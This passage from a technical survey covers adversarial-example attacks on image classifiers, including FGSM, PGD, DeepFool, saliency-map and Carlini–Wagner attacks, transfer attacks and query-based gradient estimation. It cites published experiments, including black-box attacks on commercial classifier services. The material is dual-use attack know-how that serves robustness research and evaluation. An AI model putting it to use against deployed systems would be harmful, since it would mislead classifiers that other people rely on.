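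Simon-Gabriel and colleagues partly answer the point about dimension. They agree that the original arithmetic overstates the growth, because networks with more inputs start training with smaller weights, typically about 1/√n in size. The aligned change then grows with √n rather than n. In the example with 150,528 inputs, the weights would be about 0.0026 and the score would move by about 12 instead of 47. But the score itself doesn't grow with n, because weights with random signs mostly cancel when multiplied by an image. Tanay and Griffin's ratio stays constant only if the weights line up with the image, as the smooth weights of their SVMs did.

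To see which case applies to trained networks, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to up to 256 pixels per side by copying pixels, and trained a convolutional network at each size. Clean accuracy stayed the same, but vulnerability rose roughly with √n. The increase disappeared when they trained heavily on adversarial examples, so a large input doesn't necessarily make a network vulnerable. The test used a very small attack budget, about a fifth of one brightness step.

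### How linear networks are near real images

FGSM relies on the gradient at the original image remaining useful for the whole step. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, tested this on networks made of linear pieces by calculating exactly where each piece begins and ends along a line. The line from a test image to its FGSM adversarial example crossed many pieces, typically more than a line in a random direction. The gradients along the way also differed greatly from the gradient at the original image, with an average error above 250%. Sotoudeh and Thakur concluded that the core assumption of the linear explanation is false.

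*How Local Is Local Enough?* (Szymkowiak, Bartkowiak et al., 2026) measured how far an image can move before an image encoder's response differs from the linear prediction by more than 10%. An image encoder is a network that turns a picture into features for a classifier. Across seven trained encoders, the median distance in random directions ranged from 0.05 to 0.31 brightness steps per pixel. It was even shorter in the direction to which each encoder was most sensitive. A budget of 8/255 allows eight steps per pixel, so by this standard nearly every practical attack leaves the linear region almost immediately.

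Some evidence at larger distances supports the hypothesis. *A Game Theoretic Analysis of Additive Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (2020) reproduces two-dimensional slices through the input space of a CIFAR-10 network, and the decision boundaries near many randomly chosen images look roughly straight. In *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024) argue that networks are exactly linear at tiny distances, almost linear at the distances where adversarial examples lie, and far from linear at large distances. They found that logits roughly followed the linear prediction as an image was moved toward an adversarial example, using perturbation budgets of 8/255 on CIFAR-100 and 4/255 on ImageNet.

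However, Melamed and colleagues measured networks already trained on adversarial examples. According to *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019), the loss becomes more linear as the attack used in such training takes more steps. Their result is therefore weak evidence about the ordinary networks that the hypothesis was meant to explain. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues proved in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (2021) that, with high probability, one step about √n times shorter than the input is enough to flip the output. However, their proof is for untrained networks with random weights.

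The better defence is that an attacker only needs the loss to rise, not an accurate prediction of how much. The gradient can change a great deal along the step without preventing this, because only its component in the step's direction affects the loss. Szymkowiak and colleagues examined ODIN, a method for detecting unfamiliar images that also takes one step along the sign of a gradient. On four ImageNet classifiers, the score moved in the predicted direction for at least 97.8% of images, but the median change was only 31% to 64% of the predicted size. ODIN changes each pixel by about a third of a brightness level, so this doesn't show how reliable the predicted direction is at a budget of eight levels.

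They also tested DeepFool, an attack that treats the classifier as linear and steps just past the nearest boundary of that approximation. If the classifiers were linear, the first step would change every label. It changed between 8.5% and 39.4% of them, so DeepFool had to recompute the gradient and step again for the rest.

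## Iterative attacks: projected gradient descent and minimum-distortion search

Attacks that recompute the gradient after every step solve one of two problems, both of which date from 2013. Fixed-budget attacks, like that of Biggio's group, search for the worst error that a change of limited size can cause, while minimum-distortion attacks, like that of Szegedy's group, search for the smallest change that alters the label.

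A fixed-budget attack measures robust accuracy at one value of ε. A minimum-distortion attack finds a distance for each image, and together these distances give the robust accuracy at every ε. If the distances for four images are 0.01, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.07, the attack fails on two of them at ε = 0.03, so robust accuracy there is 50%. A fixed-budget attack can also find a distance for each image if the attacker repeats it with different budgets and keeps the smallest one that works. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) used this method to compare both kinds of attack on one scale.

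### Repeating the signed step

The basic iterative method of Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, repeats the FGSM step with a small step size α:

x₀ = x

xₙ₊₁ = clip(xₙ + α · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, xₙ, y)))

The clipping moves any value outside the budget or the valid brightness range back to the nearest permitted value. Kurakin and colleagues set α to one brightness step and ran the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε iterations, with ε measured in brightness steps. A budget of eight therefore gives ten iterations, two more than a pixel needs to reach the edge of the budget.

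The basic iterative method was compared with FGSM on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, using the Inception v3 classifier and budgets from 2 to 128 brightness steps. FGSM halved accuracy at a budget of 2, and accuracy stayed at about that level up to a budget of 32. It approached zero only at 128, a budget that also made the pictures unrecognisable to people. The basic iterative method lowered accuracy more than FGSM at budgets below 48, and its finer changes left the content of the picture intact.

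An untargeted attack on ImageNet often causes only minor mistakes, such as confusing one breed of sled dog with another. Kurakin and colleagues therefore added a targeted version that lowers the loss for the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability. It made the network misclassify most images even with fairly small perturbations.

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) uses a version of projected gradient descent (PGD) that applies the same update but starts from a random point inside the budget. The projection is the clipping step. Suppose a pixel has an original value of 0.500, the budget is 8/255 and the step size is 2/255. The pixel may then range from 0.4686 to 0.5314. If it has reached 0.530 and its gradient is positive, the step takes it to 0.5378 and the projection brings it back to 0.5314. If its gradient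 is negative, it moves to 0.5222 and needs no correction. FGSM can't reverse a pixel's direction in this way because it computes the gradient only once.

Under an L2 budget, each step follows the gradient itself instead of its sign, and the projection scales the whole perturbation down to length ε if it is longer.

Because the starting point is random, separate runs can end at different adversarial examples. An attacker can restart PGD many times and needs only one run to succeed. Mądry and colleagues measured what extra steps and restarts achieve against an MNIST network that they had trained to resist PGD, with ε = 0.3:

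| Attack | Gradients per image | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | 95.6% |
| PGD, 40 steps, 1 start | 40 | 93.2% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 1 start | 100 | 91.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps, 20 starts | 800 | 90.4% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 starts | 2,000 | 89.3% |

An ordinary network takes much less effort to attack. On a CIFAR-10 network with a clean accuracy of 95.2%, FGSM at ε = 8/255 reduced accuracy to 32.7%, and seven steps of PGD reduced it to 4.1%. Increasing the number of steps to twenty lowered accuracy by only another 0.6 points.

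### Many peaks of similar height

A neural network's loss has many local maxima, and the one PGD reaches depends on its starting point. If some maxima were far higher than the rest, a few runs of PGD could easily miss them and overstate the network's robustness. Mądry and colleagues tested for this on ordinary networks and on networks trained to resist PGD, using five images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10. They started PGD from 100,000 random points around each image, ran it until the loss levelled off, and plotted the final losses.

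For each image and network, the final losses were close together, with no outliers. The maxima were about as far apart as two random points within the budget, and the perturbations were nearly at right angles. The loss dipped along the straight line between two maxima but remained well above its value at a random point.

From this, Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients of the loss with respect to the input would find much higher maxima than PGD does. A network that withstands PGD should then withstand every such "first-order" attack. They compared this restriction on the attacker to the limit on computing time assumed in cryptography. They acknowledged that isolated higher maxima could exist, but argued that first-order methods would struggle to find them.

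Ten images are a small sample, and similar losses don't guarantee the same label. When an image's highest reachable loss is near the point where the label changes, finding a slightly higher maximum can change the label. This probably explains why 20 starts lowered accuracy by about three points more than a single start in the MNIST results, even though the losses in the landscape experiment were concentrated.

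*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) tests the conjecture more rigorously and identifies the fixed step size as one weakness of PGD. Its version, Auto-PGD, starts with a step of 2ε, long enough to cross the whole permitted range. At set checkpoints, it halves the step if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving. After each halving, it returns to the best point found so far. Each update also keeps part of the previous one, a technique called momentum.

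Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network had a reported robust accuracy of 47.04%. Auto-PGD, targeting nine wrong classes in turn with a logit-based loss, reduced it to 44.28%. AutoAttack, which combines this attack with three others, reduced it to 44.04%. Better first-order attacks thus lowered this network's robust accuracy by about three points, which is a modest correction to the conjecture.

On the MNIST network, the reported accuracy under attack was 89.62%, and the combined attacks lowered it to 88.50%. Nearly all of the drop came from Square Attack, which makes random changes and never computes a gradient. On its own it lowered accuracy to 88.56%, while Auto-PGD lowered it only to 90.57%. Square Attack isn't a first-order method, so this result doesn't contradict the conjecture. But Mądry and colleagues had expected networks to be more robust to attackers without gradients, and this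 one was slightly less robust.

### DeepFool and the nearest boundary

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, approached minimum distortion through the one case that has an exact answer, a linear classifier. With two classes, the label depends on the sign of the score s(x) = w·x + b. The boundary is a flat surface, and the shortest way to it is at a right angle:

r = −(s(x) / ‖w‖₂²) · w

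Suppose w = (3, 4) and the score is 10. The squared length of w is 25, so r = −(10/25) · (3, 4) = (−1.2, −1.6). This perturbation has length 2 and lowers the score by 3.6 + 6.4 = 10, to zero. For the L∞ norm, the smallest perturbation that brings the score to zero lowers both values by 10/(3 + 4) ≈ 1.43.

A neural network's decision boundary is curved, so DeepFool replaces the score with its linear approximation at the current point, steps to the boundary of that approximation, and repeats. With two classes, this is Newton's method for finding where a function equals zero. For example, suppose the input is a single number x, the score is x² − 1, and the attack starts at x = 3. The score there is 8 and the slope is 6, so the first step goes to 1.67. The next two go to 1.13 and 1.008. The sequence approaches the boundary at 1 but never crosses it, so DeepFool multiplies the total perturbation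 by 1.02, which moves x to 0.97 and makes the score negative.

With more than two classes, DeepFool computes the distance to the boundary between the current class and each other class. It divides the gap between the two classes' scores by the length of the difference between their gradients. It then steps towards the nearest boundary, which may not be the one for the class with the second-highest score. For example, a class that trails by 6 with a gradient difference of length 6 is one unit away, while a class that trails by only 2 with a gradient difference of length 1 is two units away.

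Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues report that DeepFool usually needed fewer than three iterations. They measured the length of each perturbation relative to the length of its image and averaged the results:

| Network | DeepFool | FGSM | Szegedy's attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 0.20 | 1.0 | 0.25 |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 0.023 | 0.12 | 0.024 |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.030 | 0.13 | 0.039 |
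| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 0.0019 | 0.047 | not tested |

The comparison is unfair to FGSM, which is designed for the L∞ norm, while these figures use L2. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also gave FGSM a single ε for all images, large enough to fool the network on 90% of them. When they measured perturbations in L∞ on MNIST and CIFAR-10, DeepFool's were still smaller, but only by a factor of about two to three, compared with at least four in the table. The comparison with Szegedy's attack is fairer, and DeepFool's main advantage there was speed. On the Network in Network model, DeepFool took 1.1 seconds per image, while Szegedy's attack took more than 50.

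Each DeepFool step is the shortest move to the boundary of the current approximation, but the steps may not add up to the shortest move to the true boundary. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm is greedy and doesn't guarantee the smallest perturbation.

### Changing as few pixels as possible

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, minimised the number of altered pixels, the L0 norm. A gradient step is a poor tool for this, since it changes nearly every pixel at once. Their attack ranks the pixels and changes only the most useful ones. For each pixel i it computes aᵢ, the rate at which the target class's output rises as the pixel brightens, and bᵢ, the same rate for the sum of all other outputs. The pixel's entry in the "saliency map" is

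Sᵢ = aᵢ · |bᵢ| if aᵢ > 0 and bᵢ < 0, and 0 otherwise.

The attack sets the best pixels to full white, recomputes the map, and repeats until the network gives the target label or the number of changed pixels reaches a limit.

Few single pixels pass both tests, so the attack chooses pixels in pairs and adds their rates. In an example from Papernot and colleagues, one pixel has a = 5 and b = 0.1, and another has a = −0.5 and b = −6. Each fails a test on its own, but together they have a = 4.5 and b = −5.9, for a score of about 26.6. These values are possible for logits but not for probabilities, which always sum to 1. With probabilities, b would always equal −a, so a pixel would pass both tests or neither.

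On an MNIST network, the attack produced the chosen wrong digit in 97.10% of cases. It changed 4.02% of the pixels on average, or about 32 of 784, and took less than a second per image. Searching over pairs takes too much computation for large images. A 299 by 299 pixel image has 268,203 colour values, so the attack would have to compare about 36 billion pairs at every step. Carlini and Wagner therefore could not run it on ImageNet, and they found that it rarely succeeded without the search over pairs.

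### The Carlini–Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner designed their own attack to test a defence called defensive distillation. It returns to the form of Szegedy's attack, in which one term measures the perturbation's size and another the network's output, but changes almost every component. For the L2 norm and a target class t, it solves

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · m(x + δ)

m(x′) = max( largest other logit − logit of t, −κ )

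The function m measures how far the target class's logit is below the highest other logit. If the target's logit is 3 and the highest other logit is 8, m is 5. With κ = 0, m falls to 0 when the two are equal and stays there once the target leads, so the optimiser can then improve the objective only by shrinking the perturbation. With κ = 10, m keeps falling until the target leads by 10. A larger κ therefore produces a more confident error but requires a larger perturbation.

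The second component keeps pixel values between 0 and 1. Carlini and Wagner write each altered pixel as

xᵢ + δᵢ = ½(tanh(wᵢ) + 1)

and optimise over w. The function tanh lies between −1 and 1 for every input, so any w gives a valid pixel. A w of 0 gives 0.5, a w of 1 gives 0.88 and a w of −3 gives 0.002. This lets them use Adam, an optimiser that adapts its step size to each variable and carries over information from earlier steps. Projection after each step can interfere with that, because it moves the pixels without the optimiser taking account of the move. In their own test, however, projection gave perturbations as small as the tanh version did.

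The constant c still has to be chosen for every image. Here c multiplies the margin, but in Szegedy's attack it multiplies the perturbation's size. If c is too small, the optimiser leaves the image almost unchanged and the attack fails. If c is too large, the objective gives too little weight to the perturbation's size. Carlini and Wagner run a binary search, lowering c after a success and raising it after a failure, for 20 rounds of 10,000 Adam steps each. In 70% of cases, the smallest c that worked gave a perturbation within 5% of the best one from any c, and in 98% it was within 30%.

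Many of the resulting changes are smaller than one brightness step, so rounding the image to whole steps can undo them. Earlier work mostly ignored this, but Carlini and Wagner round every image before counting a success. Where rounding weakens the attack, they adjust pixels one at a time to restore it.

Two variants handle the other norms. The L0 variant runs the L2 attack, finds the pixel whose change contributed least, fixes it at its original value, and repeats until the attack fails. The L∞ variant penalises every change above a threshold and lowers the threshold by a tenth each time all changes fall below it. Putting the L∞ norm directly into the objective works badly because it penalises only the largest change, so the optimiser shrinks one pixel's change while another grows past it, then swaps back.

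### Logits and saturated probabilities

Carlini and Wagner compared seven loss functions on MNIST. Attacks using cross-entropy, the usual choice until then, always succeeded, but for a random target class they needed about a quarter more distortion than attacks using the margin between logits. Attacks using the margin between probabilities succeeded in only 44% of cases.

Carlini and Wagner traced the difference to how outputs change on the path from an image to its adversarial example. The target's logit rises almost in a straight line, but its probability stays near zero for most of the path and then climbs steeply. A loss based on the probability is therefore nearly flat at the start, and the optimiser doesn't move unless c is very large. For one such loss, c averaged a million. Once the probability begins to climb, the same c makes the loss far outweigh the size term, and the optimiser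 overshoots. Carlini and Wagner say a similar argument applies to cross-entropy, but this is doubtful for targeted attacks. The derivative of −ln p with respect to the target's logit is p − 1, which is close to −1 when p is near zero, so the loss isn't flat at the start.

In an untargeted attack, the gradient of cross-entropy is a sum of terms weighted by the classes' errors, which approach zero when the network is almost certain of the correct label. If the correct class's logit exceeds every other by 12, each other class has a probability of about 0.000006. The gradient is tiny, but PGD under L∞ still works because it uses only the gradient's sign. Multiplying all logits by 10 changes no label, but it raises the lead to 120 and lowers the probabilities to about 10⁻⁵², too small for a 32-bit number. The computer rounds them to zero, so the gradient is zero and PGD doesn't move. With the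 logit margin as the loss, PGD would still work, because the same scaling only makes the gradient ten times larger.

Croce and Hein found this failure in a CIFAR-10 defence from 2019. Almost every entry of the cross-entropy gradient was zero, and PGD achieved little until they divided the logits by a constant. Even Auto-PGD left the network's accuracy at 79.67% with cross-entropy, but reduced it to 41.16% with a loss based on logits. Both runs used only gradients, so PGD on cross-entropy can't serve as a universal first-order attack.

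The choice of loss matters less when a network's probabilities don't saturate. On the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, 20 steps of PGD on cross-entropy reduced accuracy to 45.8%, and 30 steps on the logit margin reduced it to 46.8%. Across 43 networks that Croce and Hein tested, the best fixed-step version of PGD reduced accuracy to an average of 54.84% with cross-entropy and 50.42% with the margin.

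### How much distortion each attack needs

Carlini and Wagner ran the main attacks on the same networks, using 1,000 images from each dataset. The averages below include only successful attacks. Success rates under 99% are in brackets.

| Norm and target | Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2, easiest class | Carlini–Wagner | 1.36 | 0.17 | 0.32 |
| L2, easiest class | DeepFool | 2.11 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
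| L0, random class | Carlini–Wagner | 16 | 13 | 410 |
| L0, random class | Saliency map | 56 | 58 | could not run |
| L∞, random class | Carlini–Wagner | 0.16 | 0.013 | 0.006 |
| L∞, random class | Basic iterative | 0.19 | 0.014 | 0.01 |
| L∞, random class | FGSM | 0.26 (42%) | 0.029 (51%) | 0.064 (2%) |

Carlini and Wagner's attack has a large advantage under L2 and L0. Part of that advantage comes from extra attempts, since they attacked every wrong class, or 100 of them on ImageNet, and kept the easiest, while DeepFool ran once. Under L∞ the basic iterative method was nearly as good, and for the easiest class on CIFAR-10 it was better, with a distortion of 0.0078 against 0.0092. FGSM did very poorly at reaching a chosen class on ImageNet. But when any wrong label counted, it succeeded on every ImageNet image with an average change of 0.004, about one brightness step, after Carlini and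 Wagner searched for the best ε for each image.

### What the attacks cost

An attack's running time depends mainly on how many gradients it computes. FGSM needs one per image, and the basic iterative method needs ten at a budget of eight brightness steps. DeepFool takes few iterations, but each requires a gradient for every class, for a total of up to 30 on a ten-class task. The Carlini–Wagner attack can take 200,000, though many of these usually add little. In 92% of cases, its optimizer, Adam, came within 5% of its final result in the first 1,000 steps of a round. None of the attacks took more than a few minutes per image, which would hardly deter a real attacker. Running time matters more to researchers who test thousands of images or compute new adversarial examples at every step of training.

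Cinà and colleagues compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks under a limit of 2,000 passes through the network per image, counting forward and backward passes separately. An attack scores 100% if it always matches the smallest perturbation found by any of the attacks. On CIFAR-10 under L∞, Auto-PGD scored 97.6% and the basic iterative method 94.6%. The weakest implementations of FGSM, Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool scored 62.9%, 62.5% and 46.8%. The limit puts the Carlini–Wagner attack at a disadvantage because its whole search for c had to fit into a small fraction of the steps its designers used.

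Under L2, Auto-PGD tied for first with DDN, a dedicated minimum-distortion attack, at 92.9%. A good fixed-budget attack combined with a search over ε can therefore solve the minimum-distortion problem about as well as a method designed for it. Nearly all the top attacks rescale the gradient so that its size doesn't determine the step length, and none of the winners uses a fixed step size.

An attack's implementation mattered as much as its algorithm. On ImageNet under L∞, one library's version of Auto-PGD scored 97%, while the original code scored 39.1%. The library defaulted to a logit-based loss, and the original used cross-entropy.

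## Attacks without the target's gradients: transfer and queries

An attacker who lacks a model's weights can't backpropagate through it, but can still attack it in two ways. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes an adversarial example on a different model, and it also fools the target. In a query attack, the attacker sends images to the target and uses its answers to decide how to change them. Biggio's group had used transfer against PDF detectors, and Lowd and Meek had used queries against spam filters. ImageNet photographs are harder because each one gives the model hundreds of thousands of input values.

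### Transfer between MNIST classifiers

Szegedy and colleagues tested the adversarial examples they had made for each MNIST classifier on the other classifiers. Each row below is a source model, and the last four columns give the error rates of the classifiers tested.

| Examples made for | Distortion | Linear, weak decay | Linear, strong decay | Network, 100 units | Network, 200 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
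| Linear, weak decay | 0.062 | 100% | 22.7% | 2% | 3.9% |
| Linear, medium decay | 0.10 | 87.1% | 35.2% | 35.9% | 27.3% |
| Linear, strong decay | 0.14 | 71.9% | 100% | 48.1% | 47% |
| Network, 100 units | 0.058 | 28.9% | 21.1% | 100% | 6.6% |
| Random noise | 0.10 | 5.0% | 18.3% | 0% | 0% |

Examples made for the weakly regularised linear classifier caused 2% error on the 100-unit network, and those made for the strongly regularised one caused 48.1%. Strong weight decay may make a linear classifier a better source, but the strongly regularised classifier's examples also had more than twice the distortion (0.14 against 0.062), and the table can't separate the two effects. The row for random noise does show that the size of the distortion alone isn't enough to cause high error.

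The classifier in the strong decay column got 21.2% of the training images wrong without any attack, so its 21.1% error on examples made for the 100-unit network is not evidence of transfer.

In a second experiment, Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training images into two halves, trained two networks of different sizes on the first half, and trained a third on the second half. Examples made for the first network, with a distortion of 0.062, caused 26.2% error on the second network and 5.9% on the third. When they scaled the same perturbations up to 0.1, the error rates rose to 98% and 43%, while random noise of that size caused less than 3% error. Perturbations just large enough to fool the network they were made for often fail on other networks, but enlarging them can make them transfer, even to a network trained on different images.

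Transfer can also show that a direct attack was too weak. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network on FGSM examples, after which an FGSM attack using the network's own gradients caused 17.9% error. Examples made for an ordinary maxout network caused 19.6% error on the same adversarially trained network. A white-box attacker could have used those examples too, so 17.9% was not the worst case.

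### Training a substitute from the target's labels

Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, attacked a network of which they could see only the labels. They uploaded the MNIST training images to MetaMind, a company whose service trained a classifier automatically and kept its design and weights hidden. The attack then built a local copy, called the substitute:

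1. Collect a small set of images and ask the target for their labels.
2. Train the substitute on these images and labels.
3. For each image x, compute the gradient of the substitute's output for the class that the target chose, and create a new image x + λ · sign(gradient).
4. Ask the target to label the new images, add them to the set, and train again.

The third step creates new images by shifting existing ones in directions where the substitute's output changes quickly, because the target's labels are most useful there. Substitutes trained on images of random noise failed to learn the task. Each round doubles the set, so 100 starting images become 6,400 after six rounds.

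Papernot and colleagues trained one substitute starting from 100 digits they had drawn on a laptop trackpad. It classified only 67.00% of test digits correctly, but 78.72% of the FGSM examples computed on it fooled MetaMind's network at ε = 0.3. Starting from 150 MNIST test images raised the substitute's accuracy to 81.20% and the transfer rate to 84.24%. With logistic regression as the substitute, 96.19% of the examples fooled a model hosted by Amazon and 88.94% fooled one hosted by Google. On traffic signs, examples from the least accurate of three substitutes transferred at least as well as those from the other two.

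The doubling soon requires many labels, so Papernot and colleagues also tried extending only a fixed number of randomly chosen images in the later rounds. With 100 starting images, three doublings and then three rounds of 400 new images, the attack needs 800 + 1,200 = 2,000 labels, compared with 6,400 for six doublings. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) uses the same technique for several kinds of substitute. Only the substitute has to be differentiable, and the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes that the attack also works against decision trees.

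The high success rates depended on easy conditions. A budget of 0.3 lets each pixel change by about 77 of the 255 brightness steps, and the target had learned a simple task. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, repeated the attack on another MNIST network and succeeded in only 40.6% of cases, even with a budget of 0.4 and a substitute of the same design as the target. When the attack had to produce a specific wrong digit, the rate fell to 7.48%. They considered the method impractical for ImageNet, where the substitute would have to be far larger and need a vast number of labelled images.

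### Several source models at once

An attacker on ImageNet can use public models trained for the same task instead of training a substitute. Liu, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016), using 100 photographs and five networks: three ResNets of different depths, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. Untargeted examples made for one network fooled another in 61% to 95% of cases. Their root mean square distortion was about 23 brightness steps, so the changes were visible, unlike those in the white-box attacks. Examples aimed at a chosen class made the second network output that class in at most 4% of cases.

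They reasoned that an image that fools several models at once is more likely to fool one more. Their targeted attack therefore averages the probabilities J₁ to Jₖ that k source models give to the target class t:

minimise −log(α₁J₁(x′) + … + αₖJₖ(x′)) + λ · d(x, x′)

The weights α sum to 1, and d measures the distortion. The attack targeted four networks together, and the resulting images were tested on a fifth. The fifth network gave the chosen class in 11% to 46% of cases, depending on which network was held out, at a distortion of about 30 steps. Untargeted examples fooled it in at least 94% of cases at about 17 steps.

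Liu and colleagues also sent images to Clarifai, a commercial classifier whose training data and list of classes they did not know. Of the targeted examples made for four networks, 76% received labels unrelated to the real content, and 18% received labels close to the chosen class. For examples made for VGG-16 alone, the figures were 57% and 2%. Liu and colleagues judged by eye whether a label was close, because Clarifai's labels differed from ImageNet's.

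### Why a chosen class transfers less often

An untargeted attack only has to move the image out of the region that a model assigns to the correct class. Liu and colleagues plotted these regions for a photograph of an anemone fish, in a plane spanned by VGG-16's gradient and a random direction. The borders of the correct region were similar for all five networks they tested, but the labels further out differed, even among the three ResNets. A step that leaves the correct region on one model therefore tends to leave it on the others, but the class it reaches depends on the model.

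A simple attack may also explore directions in which most classes never appear. No network produced more than 21 of the 1,000 ImageNet labels anywhere in the plotted plane. FGSM searches a single line, so it will rarely reach a class chosen in advance. A second plane contained the perturbation from a targeted ensemble attack. In that plane, the network left out of the ensemble had a region with the chosen label, but it was much smaller than on the four source networks. These plots fit the success rates, but they show only one photograph.

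The gradients of the five networks were almost perpendicular to one another. Goodfellow's group had attributed transfer to models learning similar weights, but such models should also have similar gradients, so this result contradicts their explanation, at least for ImageNet. Even a weak alignment can matter in so many dimensions, though. If two gradients for a 224 by 224 colour image had a cosine of 0.05, a step along one would move the image 0.05 of the step's length along the other, about 19 times the 1/388 typical of a random step.

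### Momentum and random resizing

Repeating the gradient step makes a white-box attack stronger but can make transfer worse. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, compared this to overfitting: the attack exploits details of the source model's loss that other models don't share. Their remedy was to accumulate the gradients over the steps:

gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇J(xₜ) / ‖∇J(xₜ)‖₁

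xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁)

The L1 norm in the first line is the sum of the absolute values, and dividing by it gives every gradient the same weight. Suppose one pixel's normalised gradients at three steps are 5, −2 and 3, in some small unit. The basic iterative method moves the pixel up, then down, then up. With μ = 1, the accumulated values are 5, 3 and 6, so the pixel moves up at all three steps.

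Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity*, attacked the overfitting differently. Before computing each gradient, their method enlarges the image by a random amount and pads it with a black border of random position, with probability 0.5. The perturbation then has to work on many versions of the image. They made untargeted examples for Inception v3 from 5,000 ImageNet photographs with a budget of 15 brightness steps:

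| Attack | Inception v3 (source) | Inception v4 | ResNet-152 | Adversarially trained Inception-ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 64.6% | 23.5% | 21.7% | 3.6% |
| Basic iterative | 99.9% | 14.8% | 8.9% | 1.5% |
| With random resizing | 99.9% | 35.5% | 21.4% | 2.8% |
| With momentum | 99.9% | 36.6% | 27.5% | 4.7% |
| With both | 99.9% | 63.9% | 47.9% | 7.0% |

The two changes work well together, but neither is enough against the last network, whose developers had trained it on adversarial examples from several models. Dong and colleagues did better against such networks by combining momentum with an ensemble. They left out one adversarially trained network at a time and made examples for the other six networks, which fooled the one left out in 23.3% to 40.3% of cases. Averaging the source models' logits worked better than averaging their probabilities or losses. With this attack they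 won both attack tracks of a 2017 competition at the NIPS machine learning conference. The organisers' report, *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018), gives transfer rates from a few percent to almost 100%, depending on the models and the data.

Momentum may help partly because it makes perturbations larger, a possibility Dong and colleagues mention. They took ten steps of ε/10, so a pixel reached the edge of the budget only if it moved in the same direction at every step. Momentum makes this more common, which increases the L2 norm although the L∞ budget is unchanged. As in the 2013 table, the comparison doesn't separate the effect of a perturbation's size from the effect of its direction.

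### How much two models share

In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) measured how many adversarial directions two models share. They looked for perpendicular perturbations that each raise the loss by a required amount. If the loss is treated as linear, each perturbation must have at least a fraction α of its length along the gradient. The squares of these fractions can't add up to more than 1, so at most 1/α² such directions exist. If the budget is five times the length needed along the gradient, α is 0.2 and at most 25 directions can exist.

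On two fully connected MNIST networks, with perturbations of L2 length up to 5, an average of 44 directions fooled the source network, and 25 of these also fooled the target. Random mixtures of the directions found fooled the target in 89% of cases. Convolutional networks shared far fewer directions, with about 15 fooling the source and 2 the target. The L2 limit of 5 was also large, at about 0.18 per pixel, or three times the distortion that Szegedy's group needed. *PubDef* (2023) found some evidence of a similar structure in 264 transferred perturbations for each of three CIFAR-10 images when the source models were robustly trained.

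Tramèr and colleagues also measured the distance between the decision boundaries of a source and a target network trained on MNIST. In the adversarial direction, the source's boundary was 1.64 from the image on average, and the gap between the two boundaries was only 0.32. Adversarial training of the target widened the gap to 0.63, but a perturbation of length 5 could still easily cross both boundaries. The small gap explains why going well past the source's boundary helps transfer. Later work attributes the closeness of the boundaries to features of the data that both models learn.

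Attacks do not always transfer between models. Tramèr and colleagues constructed a variant of MNIST on which adversarial examples do not transfer between linear and quadratic models, although both kinds of model are vulnerable to them.

### Estimating gradients from scores

Many online classifiers return a score with each label. An attacker can then estimate the gradient by changing a pixel slightly and observing the effect. For pixel i, Chen and colleagues use

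gᵢ ≈ (f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x − h·eᵢ)) / 2h

where f is the attack's loss, eᵢ is an image that is 1 at pixel value i and 0 elsewhere, and h is 0.0001. If the loss is 2.00008 with the pixel brightened and 1.99992 with it darkened, the estimate is 0.00016/0.0002 = 0.8. Each pixel value takes two queries. One full gradient for the 268,203 values of a 299 by 299 image therefore costs 536,406 queries, and ten steps of PGD would cost more than five million.

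Instead of computing the full gradient, the ZOO attack estimates 128 randomly chosen entries of it, changes only the corresponding entries of the perturbation, and repeats. On ImageNet it also restricts the perturbation to a grid of 32 by 32 points, which it enlarges to the size of the image. The loss is the Carlini–Wagner margin, calculated from log-probabilities instead of logits. The margin is the same either way, because the difference between two log-probabilities equals the difference between the corresponding logits. ZOO fooled Inception v3 on 88.9% of 150 photographs within 1,500 rounds, or 384,000 queries. The average L2 distortion was 1.20, against 0.37 for the white-box attack. ZOO needed about 3.9 million queries to make the network label a bagel as a grand piano, a case chosen for its difficulty.

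Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, change all the pixels at once. Their estimate uses natural evolution strategies (NES), a method for optimising without gradients. It adds random noise u to the image, subtracts the same noise from another copy, and weights u by the difference in the target class's probability P:

g ≈ (1 / 2nσ) · Σ uᵢ · (P(x + σuᵢ) − P(x − σuᵢ))

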